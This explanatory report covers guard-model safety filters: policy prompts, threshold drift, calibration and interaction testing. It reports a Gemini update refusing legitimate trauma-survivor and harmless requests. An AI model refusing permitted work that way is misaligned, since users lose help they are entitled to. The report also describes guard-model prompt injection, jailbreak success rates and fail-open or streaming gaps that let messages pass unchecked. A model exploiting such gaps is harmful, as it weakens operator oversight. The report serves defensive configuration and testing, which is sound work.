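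To teach the model to apply rules it had never seen, the researchers wrote about 500 rules by hand and used language models to expand them to 5,000. They combined these into 40,000 policies, with simulated conversations that followed or broke them. The rules include "Do not give discounts" and "Only authorize returns for orders placed in the last 60 days", neither of which falls under a standard harm category. GPT-4o labelled the conversations by judging one rule at a time, because general models judge most accurately that way. Human reviewers agreed with 92.6% of the labels in a sample weighted towards hard cases.

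On a separate test set with new rules, the largest DynaGuard model reached an F1 of 73%. Llama Guard 3, a guard model with fixed categories, reached 13%, even though Hoover and colleagues had added a category for policy violations and explained it in the prompt. They built both the training data and the test, which probably raised DynaGuard's score, but Llama Guard 3's score is too low for that to explain.

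Other designs are meant to save time on easy cases. *SingGuard* describes a hybrid mode that stops after a "safe" or "unsafe" label when the model is confident, and a slow mode that goes through the policy rule by rule. Li and colleagues have their model work out what the user is trying to do, pick the rules that seem relevant and check only those. The model will miss a violation if it fails to pick the right rule.

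### Turning a policy document into a prompt

Companies write policies for employees and lawyers, so someone has to rewrite them before a guard model can use them. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), produced with the open-source safety group ROOST, recommends four parts: an instruction, definitions of key terms, criteria for what does and doesn't violate the policy, and short examples close to the boundary. It advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", and recommends stating which rule takes precedence when rules conflict. Policies of 400 to 600 tokens seemed to work best in early tests, though the models could handle about 10,000.

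Databricks, which allows 5,000 characters for a custom guardrail, similarly advises customers to list counterexamples. One of its sample prompts flags questions about competitors but makes an exception for a customer who runs a rival product as a backup and wants help with configuration. Databricks also recommends a separate guardrail for each concern, which is consistent with OpenAI's finding that each additional policy in the prompt slightly reduces accuracy, and with how Hoover and colleagues labelled their data. However, Databricks permits only three blocking guardrails on input and three on output, which limits how far an operator can follow this advice.

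*Policy-as-Prompt* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) describes a system that reads a company's design documents and extracts sentences that limit what an AI application may receive or produce. The system sorts these sentences into acceptable and unacceptable inputs and outputs, adds examples from the documents, and writes the result into a prompt for a guard model. A security engineer then approves the prompt, rejects it or asks for changes.

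The extraction step missed most of the rules. For a human resources application, the best model, OpenAI's o1, found 53% of the rules that security engineers had identified. For a security monitoring application it found 19%, and no other reported model found more than 18% for either application. With the finished prompts, GPT-4o classified between 68% and 73% of test inputs and outputs correctly. Kholkar and Ahuja consider this "highly effective as a first-line defense", which seems too strong, since the filter got more than a quarter of cases wrong. The models are also old now. But the experiment shows that a system can follow its prompt perfectly while the prompt omits half of the company's policy, a problem that testing the guard model alone would miss.

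### Training a filter for each policy

Fatehkia, Altinisik and colleagues (2025) argue in *PAM* that most organisations have a few policies that seldom change, so it is wasteful for a filter to process the full policy text for every message. Their system uses the policy to create training data for a small filter, which then runs without the text.

The process first splits the policy into separate rules. For each rule, language models write questions that users might ask, and other models write replies that keep or break the rule. Models with safety training often refuse to write the replies that break the rule, so models without it write those. A panel of language models scores each reply from 1, a severe violation, to 5, full compliance, and the average becomes the label. The best version of the filter adds a small scoring component for each rule to an existing model, so one pass gives a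 separate score for every rule.

On the researchers' four benchmarks, covering content for children, vegan users, cultural norms and medical advice, the filter ran 5 to 100 times faster than models that read the policy. It agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. The operator can choose a different threshold for each rule, such as a strict one for a public chatbot and a looser one for staff.

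PAM turns a written policy into a numeric filter, and the two can differ. After an operator edits a rule, the filter enforces the old text until it is retrained on newly generated data, though the settings page may already show the new text. The training labels also come from a panel of language models, so if the panel misapplies the policy, the filter learns the same mistake. An operator should therefore test a PAM filter against the current written policy, using labels from people who have read it.

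### What a threshold offers

The plainest argument for numeric thresholds is that they take less time and computing power to apply. Microsoft estimates that its guardrails add 50 to 100 milliseconds at each checkpoint. A guard model that reasons about a policy has to write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, and OpenAI reported in 2025 that safety reasoning had used as much as 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers first and sends Safety Reasoner only the content they flag. It also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

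Numbers are also ordered, so if the scores are stable, lowering the threshold from 0.70 to 0.65 can change the outcome only for messages that score between those values, all of which go from allowed to blocked. There may be many such messages, but an operator who keeps the scores can count them before making the change, without running the model again. Microsoft's annotations allow a coarser version of this count, because they can report the severity level even when a filter doesn't block.

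An operator can also derive a threshold from an explicit budget for errors. The ShieldGemma team criticised guard models that give only a yes or no because they leave no room for customised thresholds. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), the researchers choose the threshold on a set of labelled examples to meet a target for precision, recall or cost. A cost target has a simple solution if the scores are well calibrated. Suppose a missed violation costs *m* and a wrongly blocked message costs *w*. Allowing a message with score *s* has an expected cost of *sm*, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *s*)*w*. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

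*s* ≥ *w* / (*w* + *m*).

If one missed violation is as bad as nine wrong blocks, the threshold should be 0.1. Many operators would find that surprisingly low. The formula is only as reliable as the calibration, but to use it the operator must state how bad each error is, and an auditor can later check whether the errors stayed within the error budget.

### What a written policy offers

Supporters of written policies reply that this precision is useless if the score measures the wrong thing. Hoover and colleagues cite Air Canada, which a tribunal held responsible for a refund that its chatbot had wrongly offered. No setting of a violence or hate filter would have stopped that. They also mention a medical service that wants to block sexual content but allow discussion of anatomy. A threshold can block more or less of what the classifier scores as sexual, but it can't make an exception for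 anatomy. Microsoft recognises this limit in its troubleshooting advice, which suggests that medical, educational or creative content may need a custom policy.

A written policy can state an exception in a sentence, and its writer does not have to be an engineer. OpenAI lists "policy crafters" among the intended users of gpt-oss-safeguard and suggests that they use the model to find definitions that are too broad. They can change a rule and see the effect the same day, whereas a classifier would need new training data for each change. OpenAI says that changing policies this quickly lets it begin a launch with strict ones and relax them as it learns more about the risks.

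The verdict can also come with a reason, which can help a model correct its answer as well as support appeals. Hoover and colleagues had DynaGuard explain which instruction a small chatbot had violated, then had the chatbot try again. The chatbot's accuracy on an instruction-following test rose from 57.3% to 63.8%, while feedback from three other guard models didn't help. But an explanation isn't proof of how the guard model decided. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented content, including statements that don't match the policy it received.

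The main objection to written policies is that a small edit may have a large effect. Adding one adjective to a rule might change no verdicts or a tenth of them, in both directions, and the operator cannot tell which from the text. Even Weng and colleagues' purely cosmetic rewordings changed some verdicts. Fatehkia and colleagues call this the "fragility" of policies in prompts. OpenAI's answer is to run the new policy on sample content before rolling it out. This requires running the model on every sample item again, and it measures the effect only on the sample, so the effect on other messages could be larger. It is also not yet clear how far a guard model's verdicts follow the text rather than its training.

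Written policies also have a security problem, because the guard model reads the policy and the suspicious message in the same prompt, and the message can contain its own instructions. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to give the operator's instructions priority. When OpenAI tested this with user messages that tried to make the model say "access granted" against its instructions, the larger model resisted 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%. The test used the models as chatbots, which OpenAI advises against, so the rates for classification may be quite different. Operators should still test with a few messages that try to dictate the verdict.

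### A health forum with a dial and then with a text

Suppose a health forum welcomes stories of recovery but bans dosing advice, because members have been telling one another how many pills to take. The operator first tries Microsoft's self-harm filter, which looks like the closest match. The middle column of the table shows how Microsoft's published descriptions apply to three invented posts.

| Post | Likely self-harm level | What the forum wants |
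|---|---|---|
| "I had bulimia for six years. I've been in treatment since March." | Low | Allow |
| "Those diet pills only work if you take two." | Low | Block |
| "If one blood pressure tablet isn't enough, take two." | Safe | Block |

Microsoft's "low" level includes both personal experiences, such as seeking professional help, and instructions for drastic weight loss, so the first two posts both fall under it. The filter removes both the recovery story and the advice about diet pills if the operator blocks content rated low or higher, and allows both if the operator blocks only medium or higher. The third post has nothing to do with self-harm, so it counts as safe, and Microsoft doesn't block safe content at any setting.

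No threshold can separate these posts, because all dosing advice would have to score higher than all recovery stories, and here the tablet post scores lower. The problem is worse with more severe stories, because the medium level also covers both personal experiences of self-harm and advice on how to do it. The fault is in the category rather than numeric scoring, since a filter trained to score dosing advice, as PAM would allow, could put the posts in the right order.

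With a guard model that reads policies, the operator can write the distinction down:

> Instructions: Decide whether the post gives dosing advice. Answer 1 if it does and 0 if it does not.
>
> Definition: Dosing advice tells someone else how much of a medicine to take, when to take it, or how to change or stop a dose.
>
> Violates (1): Any dosing advice, even if the writer also recommends seeing a doctor.
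>
> Safe (0): The writer's own history of illness, treatment or recovery, including the amounts taken.
>
> Examples: "If one isn't enough, take two" is 1. "I was taking twelve a day when I asked for help" is 0.

The words about seeing a doctor matter. *CourtGuard* (2026) contains a policy for gpt-oss-safeguard that prohibits recommending medical actions without expressing uncertainty or suggesting a consultation. A forum that used this policy would probably allow "Take two, but check with your doctor". Allowing that may be sensible for a general chatbot, but this forum's rule prohibits it.

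The new text should handle all three posts. Then a member writes, "Two tablets always did the trick for me." This is the writer's own history, so the policy allows it, but other members will read it as advice. The operator changes "tells someone else" to "tells or implies to someone else". The guard model may now block the tablet post and change no other verdicts, or it may also start blocking "My doctor cut my dose slowly, and it took four months", which is the kind of story the forum wants. The operator can only find out by running a collection of old posts through both versions and reading the ones whose verdicts changed.

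The operator could also combine a written policy with numeric thresholds. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* puts the policy and the content in one prompt and then applies a threshold to the probability of a violation. *AdaGuard* (2026) mentions two newer tools, Jev and Laya, that let developers phrase a policy check as a question and get a probability back. The forum could block posts above 0.9 and send those between 0.4 and 0.9 to a moderator. This may work less well with a model that reasons before answering, because the reasoning often determines the answer and pushes the probability close to 0 or 1. The operator also has to choose both thresholds again when the policy text changes. For example, adding "or implies" will probably raise the scores of posts that mention amounts.

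## Whether a threshold keeps its meaning when the model or the traffic changes

Threshold drift is a change in what an unchanged threshold blocks. Because of it, an operator who never edits the policy may still have to choose the threshold again. For example, if a forum blocks posts that score 0.9 or higher, an update could cause twice as many harmless posts to be blocked while the settings page still shows 0.9.

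### What changes while the threshold stays the same

The most obvious reason a threshold's meaning might change is a new guard model. AWS replaces the models behind its filters automatically, and an operator who runs a downloaded guard model will eventually want a better one. A score of 0.7 from the new version may not mark the same kind of message as a 0.7 from the old one.

The operator can also cause drift by replacing the main model, because the output filter then judges replies written in a different style. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine downloadable guard models on replies that ten chat models had given to jailbreak attacks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It reports the expected calibration error for each guard model. This is the gap between the model's average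 confidence and the share of its verdicts that were right, calculated within groups of verdicts with similar confidence and then averaged, with larger groups given more weight.

The first version of Meta's Llama Guard had an error of 10.5% on replies from Llama 2 but 49.4% on replies from a model called Solar. Meta had trained Llama Guard on replies from its own Llama models, and Liu and colleagues suspect that training on a single source causes such unevenness. They say guard models trained on more varied replies generalise better, though the error for one of these, HarmBench-Mistral, still ranged from 3.0% to 30.1%. Two guard models classified all of Qwen's replies correctly, so some of the sets of replies were probably small, and chance may explain part of the spread. Still, the differences are large enough that an operator should recheck the output filter's threshold whenever the main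 model changes.

New traffic can have the same effect when both models stay the same. Suppose a homework helper opens to nursing students, who ask about overdoses. Each message gets the score it would have got before, but more of the harmless ones now score close to the threshold. An output filter's scores can shift even if the replies don't change, because a guard model's score for a reply also depends on the question. Liu and colleagues gave three versions of Llama Guard a blank reply, which can't be unsafe. The models' average probability of "safe" was 62% to 63% after a safe question and 16% to 29% after an unsafe one.

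A changed default alters the threshold itself, but only for operators who never set one. Google's default of "Off" applies to Gemini 2.5 and later models, so an operator who upgrades from an older model may get a different filter without choosing it. Operators can avoid this by setting every threshold explicitly, including those that match the current default.

### A worked example

Drift is easiest to calculate in log-odds, the gap between a guard model's raw scores for "unsafe" and "safe". A log-odds of 0 corresponds to a score of 0.5. Suppose the log-odds of harmless messages follow a bell curve with mean −3 and standard deviation 1.2. A threshold of 0 is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the filter blocks 0.6% of harmless messages. If an update moves the mean to −2.4, the same threshold is only 2 standard deviations above it, and the filter blocks 2.3%. For a service that handles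 100,000 harmless messages a day, the number wrongly blocked would rise from about 620 to about 2,280.

To restore the old rate, the operator has to put the threshold 2.5 standard deviations above the new mean:

−2.4 + 2.5 × 1.2 = 0.6.

The new threshold is a score of about 0.65 instead of 0.5, an increase of 0.6 in log-odds. Its effect on recall depends on how the update changed the scores of harmful messages. Suppose the log-odds of these messages had mean 2 and standard deviation 1.5 before the update. If the update raised only the scores of harmless messages, the new threshold cuts recall from 91% to 82%, so nearly twice as many violations get through. If the update raised the log-odds of every message by 0.6, the new threshold restores both recall and the false positive rate to their previous values.

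| | Threshold | Harmless messages blocked | Harmful messages caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0 | 0.6% | 91% |
| Only harmless scores rise | 0 | 2.3% | 91% |
| Only harmless scores rise | 0.6 | 0.6% | 82% |
| All scores rise by 0.6 | 0 | 2.3% | 96% |
| All scores rise by 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6% | 91% |

Users would complain about wrongly blocked messages equally often in both cases. To find out whether raising the threshold will reduce recall, the operator needs labelled harmful messages that both versions have scored.

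A change in traffic can produce a similar jump. Suppose the guard model stays the same, but a tenth of the harmless messages now come from new users, whose messages have scores that average −1.5 with the same standard deviation. The filter blocks 10.6% of the new users' harmless messages, which raises the overall rate from 0.6% to 1.6%, even though the rate for existing users stays at 0.6%. Raising the threshold would block fewer of the new users' harmless messages but would also let through more violations from everyone.

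### Evidence from swapped models

The most direct evidence on real safety filters comes from the same 2024 study, which tested three successive versions of Llama Guard on the same collections of messages. On harmful requests from HarmBench, the calibration error fell from 68.1% to 30.3% and then to 8.8%. On a collection that OpenAI released for testing moderation, it rose from 9.0% to 13.7% and then to 13.9%. An operator who upgraded could therefore have seen calibration improve greatly or worsen slightly, depending on the traffic. But Liu and colleagues did not carry a threshold over from one version to the next, so their results don't show how many verdicts would have changed.

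Three studies from 2026 examined what happens to a threshold when the model changes, but none concerns safety filters, so they are only analogies. In *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, Talukder and Haque (2026) tested small models that decide whether an assistant should interrupt a conversation to offer a hint. Each produces a score, as a guard model does. For each of six models, the researchers found the threshold at which it would interrupt wrongly 2% of the time. The highest threshold was more than three times the lowest.

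A model's accuracy did not predict its best threshold. SmolLM2-360M and Gemma-3-1B had similar F1 scores of 78% and 76%, but their best thresholds were 0.62 and 0.24. Running a model at another model's threshold lowered its F1 by up to 28 points. Most of the models came from different developers, so the best thresholds for two versions of one guard model may differ less.

The second analogy does compare versions. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) asked twenty language models to rate papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine learning conference, on a scale from 1 to 4. A rating of 3 or 4 counted as accepting the paper. The share of papers accepted fell by 52 percentage points between an earlier and a later version of Claude Opus, on 183 randomly drawn submissions, and by 53 points between two versions of Gemini, on 60 submissions. Rerunning the same version on a sample of 24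 papers moved at most five of them across the accept threshold, so random variation can't account for the drops. OpenAI's models changed less, accepting between 0% and 29% of papers in every generation.

Most of the change seems to have been in the models' threshold for accepting a paper. On a set of 57 papers, the shares that Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.5 accepted differed by 44 percentage points, but their rankings of the papers had a correlation of 0.73. That is lower than the 0.87 and 0.94 between two runs of the same version, so the ranking also changed somewhat.

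Guo also tried to keep the threshold constant by telling the models that about 30% of submissions are accepted and that they should rate accordingly. Opus 4.6 then accepted 92% of the papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. An operator who writes the desired block rate into a policy may therefore not prevent drift.

Part of the drift arose before the models chose a rating. Guo removed the scores from each version's reviews and had both versions rate the remaining text. Averaged over the two raters, the newer Opus version's critiques had an accept share 35 points lower than the older version's. When the critiques were rewritten in neutral language, the newer version's listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper and the older version's listed 12. A guard model that reasons before its verdict could drift in the same way, by finding more violations in the same message. The operator would then have to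 compare the written reasons as well as the scores.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, offer the most useful account of what can change. They had older and newer versions of three open models (Qwen, Gemma and Mistral) score the same 348 research proposals, and they describe a model's score as

*s*(*x*) = *g*(*w* · *z*(*x*) + *b*).

Here *z*(*x*) holds the model's assessments of proposal *x* on each criterion, such as soundness and novelty. The weights *w* combine them, *b* is an offset, and *g* is a rising curve that turns the result into a score. If only *b* changes, all the scores shift together and the proposals keep their order, which Zhang and Yang call a change of origin. If *w* changes, some pairs of proposals trade places, which is a change of order. If *g* becomes nearly flat, the model gives almost everything the same score and loses resolution.

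Qwen's scores mainly shifted as a whole, with the new version more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma's scores changed order, because the new version was harsher on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. This may well have been an improvement, since the new version also separated sound proposals from flawed ones much better, but an old threshold would no longer have worked as intended. Mistral's new version lost resolution and gave 93% of the proposals the same score, even though it still wrote specific criticisms of each one. Rewording the prompt partly fixed this, and the same version still distinguished good work from bad when it scored code reviews.

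In the worked example, raising every score by 0.6 changes only the origin, so a new threshold solves the problem. When only the harmless scores rise, some harmless messages score higher than harmful ones, and no threshold can separate the two groups.

The direction of drift is hard to predict, so an operator who assumes that a new model will be more cautious may be wrong. Qwen became more lenient, while the newer Claude and Gemini reviewers became stricter. GPT-5.5 was also stricter than GPT-5.4 when Zhang and Yang had both score proposals. Safety filters may drift less than these models, because judging research is more subjective than recognising a threat, and because a platform can adjust a new filter's scores before release. But the cases are similar enough that an operator should test for drift.

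### Reports of Gemini ignoring its settings

On 6 May 2025, Google released a new preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers who requested the March preview by its dated name, ending in "03-25", began to receive the May model instead. Kilpatrick (2025) announced the switch near the end of Google's post, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, and told developers they didn't need to do anything. Many developers had assumed that a dated name would always refer to the same model, as the forum thread *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* shows. Others in the thread replied that Google had always reserved the right to change previews.

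One developer built a tool that helped survivors of rape and other trauma turn their accounts into reports for police, lawyers or therapists. In a forum post, *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*, the developer wrote that the new model refused to engage with these accounts even with every filter disabled. Techzine's *Google's new AI model harms victim support* reported that the update appeared to have made the filter settings "unusable", and that Google knew about the report but had not explained the cause.

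The complaint is credible, but the filter settings may have worked. The post describes refusals and empty boilerplate, which the main model writes. If the main model had become more cautious, the system could have allowed much less than before even with the adjustable filters off, as configured, and no filter setting would have helped. However, Techzine describes the content as automatically blocked, and another user, Pierrot_Sala, in *Safety Settings Error*, blamed a separate filter that users can't turn off. Both things may have happened. A developer in this position should save the raw responses, because a refusal written by the main model and a block by a filter need different fixes.

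A similar complaint arose in March 2026 about Google AI Studio, a website where developers try out Gemini models. Participants in the thread *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?* said a filter was now erasing complete answers. One of them, Balinor, dated the change to around 10 or 11 March. Users were still asking for an explanation two weeks later. By 20 November, the thread had 322 replies and more than 22,000 views, according to a forum listing.

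So many complaints about the same behaviour make it likely that something changed, but they don't show what. Google could have tightened a protection that the settings don't control or, as one participant suspected, introduced a bug.

The evidence for a third case, in August 2026, is weaker. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) claims that an update to the Gemini app around 26 August sharply tightened its filters, and that the app's rating in Google's store then fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars. The article relies on user reports and gives two dates for one of them, the later of which is after the article was published. Google's release notes mentioned no change to the filters.

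Complaints also began too early for this explanation. Israel Hayom's *Is Google deliberately dumbing down Gemini* (2026) reported on 6 August that users already thought Google had tightened its safety systems. Other users in the article complained about forgotten context and poor code analysis, which could also have lowered the app's rating. The late-August tightening is therefore unconfirmed. Even if it happened, it would not be a conformance failure, because the consumer app has no safety sliders for users to set.

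### How to detect a silent change

The easiest test is to record which version each response reports. During the Gemini switch, a developer who had requested the March model found the May model's name in the response data. This test works only if the application saves that field. Even then, the field usually identifies the main model but not the filters around it.

If the version field is missing or suspect, the operator has to compare behaviour. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, developers sent the same prompts to Gemini under different model names. They fixed the random seed, set the temperature to 0, which makes a model choose its most likely next word each time, and compared the text, word probabilities and token counts. On Vertex AI, Google's enterprise platform, the March and May names gave completely different results, so they concluded that the March model was still running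 there.

This was an informal test, and the developers posted their conclusions without the data. The method is sound if the tester also repeats the prompts under each name and compares the answers, because a hosted model may not repeat its answers exactly even at temperature 0. Matching probabilities over many prompts are strong evidence that two names lead to the same model, while different text is weaker evidence that they lead to different models.

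Filters need another approach, since many return only a level or a verdict. In the worked example, an operator who reran 200 randomly chosen harmless messages would expect about one block before the update and four or five after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A better test would use 200 harmless messages that scored between −1 and 0 before the update, none of which was blocked then. If the update raised each harmless score by 0.6, the filter would now block about 80 of them. On a platform that reports only levels, the operator can choose messages rated one level below the blocking level, though some of these will be far from the boundary.

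The operator can separate the causes by running two versions of this test. The first sends saved replies straight to the output filter, if the platform allows this, and the second sends saved prompts through the whole system. If the verdicts on the saved replies change, the guard model or its configuration has changed. If only the verdicts on the saved prompts change, the main model or an input filter has probably changed. If neither set of verdicts changes but the share of blocked messages keeps rising in live use, the traffic has probably changed.

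### Pinning a version

Pinning means using a specific version of a model instead of the newest one. It works best for guard models that an operator can download, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, because nobody else can replace the file. The operator misses any improvements in later versions, and a pinned guard model's results can still drift if the main model or the traffic changes.

A pin on a hosted model lasts only as long as the provider supports it. The Gemini switch showed that even a dated name may not keep pointing to the same model. In a statement quoted in *Gemini 2.5 Pro From 0506 to 0605*, Google announced that support for the May preview, which had replaced the March one, would end on 19 June, about six weeks after its release. According to a reply in the forum thread *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, requests for it now go to the general Gemini 2.5 Pro model. Both were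 previews, and a provider may keep its finished models stable for longer. The operator should still test the next version while the pin lasts, since the old one will eventually be withdrawn.

### Rerunning an anchor set

Before relying on a new version, the operator can test it on an anchor set, which is a fixed collection of labelled cases. Zhang and Yang propose a protocol that uses about 200 calls to the new model to answer the following questions in order.

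1. Has the model lost resolution? If more than half of the cases get the same score, or if the scores barely separate good cases from bad ones, the operator shouldn't deploy it.
2. Has the order changed? If the old and new rankings agree less well than two runs of either version, the operator should rescore everything with the new version or keep the old one.
3. Has only the origin changed? If more than 10% of cases have crossed the threshold, the operator should recalibrate.

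The order of the questions matters because recalibration can't fix a model that gives every case the same score. Zhang and Yang set these limits after seeing most of their data, then applied them to two pairs of commercial models. The protocol's recommendation for both pairs was to recalibrate. For a safety filter, the anchor set should contain clear violations, plainly harmless messages and many borderline cases of both kinds.

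The main weakness of anchors is that they may not resemble the traffic. In Zhang and Yang's experiment, the new Gemma was stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but by only 0.11 on a wider pool, where the difference could have been due to chance. The anchors badly understated the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, which was stricter by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors and 0.73 on the pool. The share of proposals that crossed the line was 12.5% on the anchors and 33% on the pool. Adding recent messages to the anchor set helps, provided the operator keeps the old ones so that results remain comparable.

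### Recalibrating the scores

Recalibration converts new scores to the old scale, or moves the threshold to compensate. The simplest method is to match quantiles. The operator runs both versions on the same sample of messages and chooses the new threshold so that the new version blocks the same share as the old one did. If *F*<sub>old</sub>(*t*) and *F*<sub>new</sub>(*t*) are the shares of the sample scoring below *t*, the new threshold is

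τ<sub>new</sub> = *F*<sub>new</sub><sup>−1</sup>(*F*<sub>old</sub>(τ<sub>old</sub>)).

On the harmless messages in the worked example, this gives 0.6. The method needs no labels if the operator only wants to restore the overall block rate, but it can restore that rate while blocking different messages than before. It also fails when a model starts giving many messages the same score. If 93% of messages share one score, any threshold must block all or none of them.

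Both versions must score the same sample, because a change in traffic can also change the block rate. Suppose 1% of messages are harmful and the original filter in the worked example blocks about 1.5% of traffic. Then an organised attack raises the harmful share to 5%. An automatic system that corrected for this as drift, by keeping the block rate at 1.5%, would have to raise the threshold until recall fell from 91% to about 30%, and most of the attack would get through.

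Zhang and Yang tested a more flexible method that fits a rising curve between old and new scores on the anchors. They used it to predict which proposals the new Qwen would place in its top 30%, without having it score all of them. Recalibration raised F1 from 0.777 to 0.833. A rising curve can't change the order of the old scores, so the gain probably came from combining converted old scores with new scores for the proposals that Qwen had already rescored. The F1 measures agreement with the new model, which may itself be wrong. On Gemma, every conversion they tried predicted the new scores worse than the unconverted old scores did.

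Liu and colleagues tried corrections on real guard models. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a positive constant, which can make an overconfident model's scores better match how often it is right. It can't fix a shift at a threshold of 0, because the division doesn't change the sign of the log-odds. Contextual calibration subtracts the log-odds that the model gives to a blank message, which corrects a shift and needs no labels. It reduced the average error slightly for most guard models that checked prompts. For MD-Judge, which checks replies, it raised the error from 11.4% to 33.3%. An operator should therefore test any correction on labelled messages before using it.

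An operator may be unable to apply even a good estimate of the right threshold on a platform that offers only preset levels. If the best setting lies between "medium" and "high", the operator has to accept too many wrong blocks or missed violations, or add a custom filter for messages that score between the two levels.

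## Whether settings interact in ways that one-at-a-time tests miss

A recalibrated threshold is right for the configuration in which the operator tested it. If something else changes, such as how the application delivers its replies, the threshold may behave differently or stop working. Testers usually change one setting at a time and leave the others at their defaults. This makes failures easy to explain, but it misses those that occur only when two settings change together.

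MuleSoft's gateway has a documented failure that appears only when two settings, moderation and streaming, are both on. The gateway passes messages between an application and a language model, and can have Amazon's guardrails check them. MuleSoft's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails Policy* describes a "Moderate Response" option that checks each reply before the user gets it, but the gateway doesn't moderate streamed replies, which appear on the screen a few words at a time as the model writes them. A tester who turned on only moderation would see the gateway block bad replies, and testing streaming alone wouldn't reveal the problem because moderation would be off.

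Testers have to test ordinary product options, such as streaming, together with safety settings. A developer might turn on streaming to make a chatbot feel faster, months after someone else tested the guardrail.

The gateway's "Fail Open" option, which lets traffic through when the guardrail call fails, also interacts with the time limit for that call, which is five seconds by default and can be as short as one. A shorter limit causes more timeouts. Each timeout produces an error message if Fail Open is off, but lets a message through unchecked if it is on. MuleSoft's sample configuration for high availability combines Fail Open with a three-second limit.

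Fail Open may also interact with the check that an answer is supported by a source text. For this check, the operator has to fill in two fields, which locate the source and the user's question. If only one is filled in, Amazon's service returns an error. The manual's wording suggests that the gateway treats this error as a failed call. If so, an operator with Fail Open on would have no working guardrail at all, while one with it off would notice the mistake because the gateway would reject the requests.

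### Interactions and covering arrays

A failure is a t-way interaction if it occurs when t settings have particular values and disappears when any one of those values changes. The streaming failure is a two-way interaction. The half-configured source check would be a three-way interaction, since it occurs only when one field is filled in, the other is empty and Fail Open is on.

Other interactions change how often something happens. Suppose *A* and *B* are settings that can be on or off, and *r*<sub>10</sub> is the share of messages blocked with *A* on and *B* off. The size of the interaction is

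*I* = (*r*<sub>11</sub> − *r*<sub>01</sub>) − (*r*<sub>10</sub> − *r*<sub>00</sub>).

The first bracket is the effect of turning on *A* when *B* is on, and the second is its effect when *B* is off. If *I* is zero, a test of *A* alone correctly measures its effect whether *B* is on or off.

Testing every configuration soon becomes impossible, since ten settings with four levels each give more than a million. A covering array of strength t is a much smaller set of configurations in which every combination of values of any t settings appears at least once. Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, give an example with three operating systems, three browsers, two kinds of network and two databases. That makes 36 configurations, but a compatibility rule forbids two of them. Nine of the remaining 34 are enough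 to include every permitted pair of values, because each configuration covers six pairs. Testers should also leave out some combinations of safety settings, such as Microsoft's groundedness check applied to an agent, where it has no effect.

Testers stop at a small t because most known software faults involve few settings. According to Qin and colleagues, Kuhn and colleagues analysed fault reports from several software projects and found that testing all pairs could detect over 70% of the faults, and testing all triples about 90%. A similar study found that six-way tests could detect nearly all of them. These figures cover only reported faults, so they may underestimate how many faults occur only with a rare combination of many values.

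In *Better Safe Than Sorry!*, Stöckle, Sammereier and colleagues (2023) applied covering arrays to security settings because administrators avoid published security guides for fear that a recommended setting will break something. A guide for Windows 10 had 507 rules, each of which an administrator could apply or leave out. Covering every pair of rules took 20 configurations, while the largest array the researchers generated, at a higher strength, had 5,545. For each configuration, they applied the chosen rules to a virtual machine, tested the software the company needed, and recorded what failed. They then trained a decision tree on the results to identify the rules that caused the failures.

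This last step makes up for the main disadvantage of a covering array. When a configuration that differs from the default in 250 places fails, the tester can't tell which difference mattered without comparing it with other configurations. Stöckle and colleagues also had to reset the machine between runs, because a rule left over from one configuration could cause a failure in the next. They assumed that it would never take more than six rules to trigger a failure, and acknowledged that they based this on software data because nobody had collected such data for security settings.

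### Six runs instead of 48

*Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025) tested all 48 configurations of a small guardrail system, so its results show what a covering array would have found. The instructions for the main model, Mistral-7B, could include any combination of four short passages. JB1 told it to ignore attempts to bypass the rules, and JB2 told it not to role-play as an unsafe system. MW1 prohibited malware, and MW2 gave more specific guidance on refusing harmful coding requests. A separate classifier estimated the probability that an exchange was harmful, and a filter with three modes (none, mild and strict) used this score to decide whether to replace the answer with a refusal. Each configuration received 50 malware requests, 50 jailbreak prompts and 50 harmless prompts.

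The following six configurations contain every pair of values. The last column gives the share of jailbreak prompts that the study counted as successful.

| Filter | JB1 | JB2 | MW1 | MW2 | Successful jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Off | Off | Off | On | 98% |
| None | On | On | On | Off | 98% |
| Mild | Off | Off | On | Off | 88% |
| Mild | On | On | Off | On | 90% |
| Strict | Off | On | Off | Off | 90% |
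| Strict | On | Off | On | On | 94% |

Covering every pair of settings takes at least six runs, because the three filter modes and the two values of any passage make six pairs. Covering every triple takes 15 runs. Changing one setting at a time from the bare configuration would take seven runs, one more than the pairwise array, and would never test two passages together or a passage with a filter.

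The six runs also represent the whole grid well. Their average jailbreak success rates are 98% with no filter, 89% with the mild filter and 92% with the strict one, compared with 98%, 90% and 92% across all the published results.

The strict filter seems to let more through than the mild one because of how the study defines them. Mild replaces an answer if the probability of harm is at least 0.5, and strict does so only if it is at least 0.8. The published table includes both modes for 15 of the 16 sets of passages. Strict let through more jailbreaks than mild in 11 of those sets and the same number in the other four. A relation test would have caught the mistake with one saved answer that scored 0.6, which mild replaces and strict allows.

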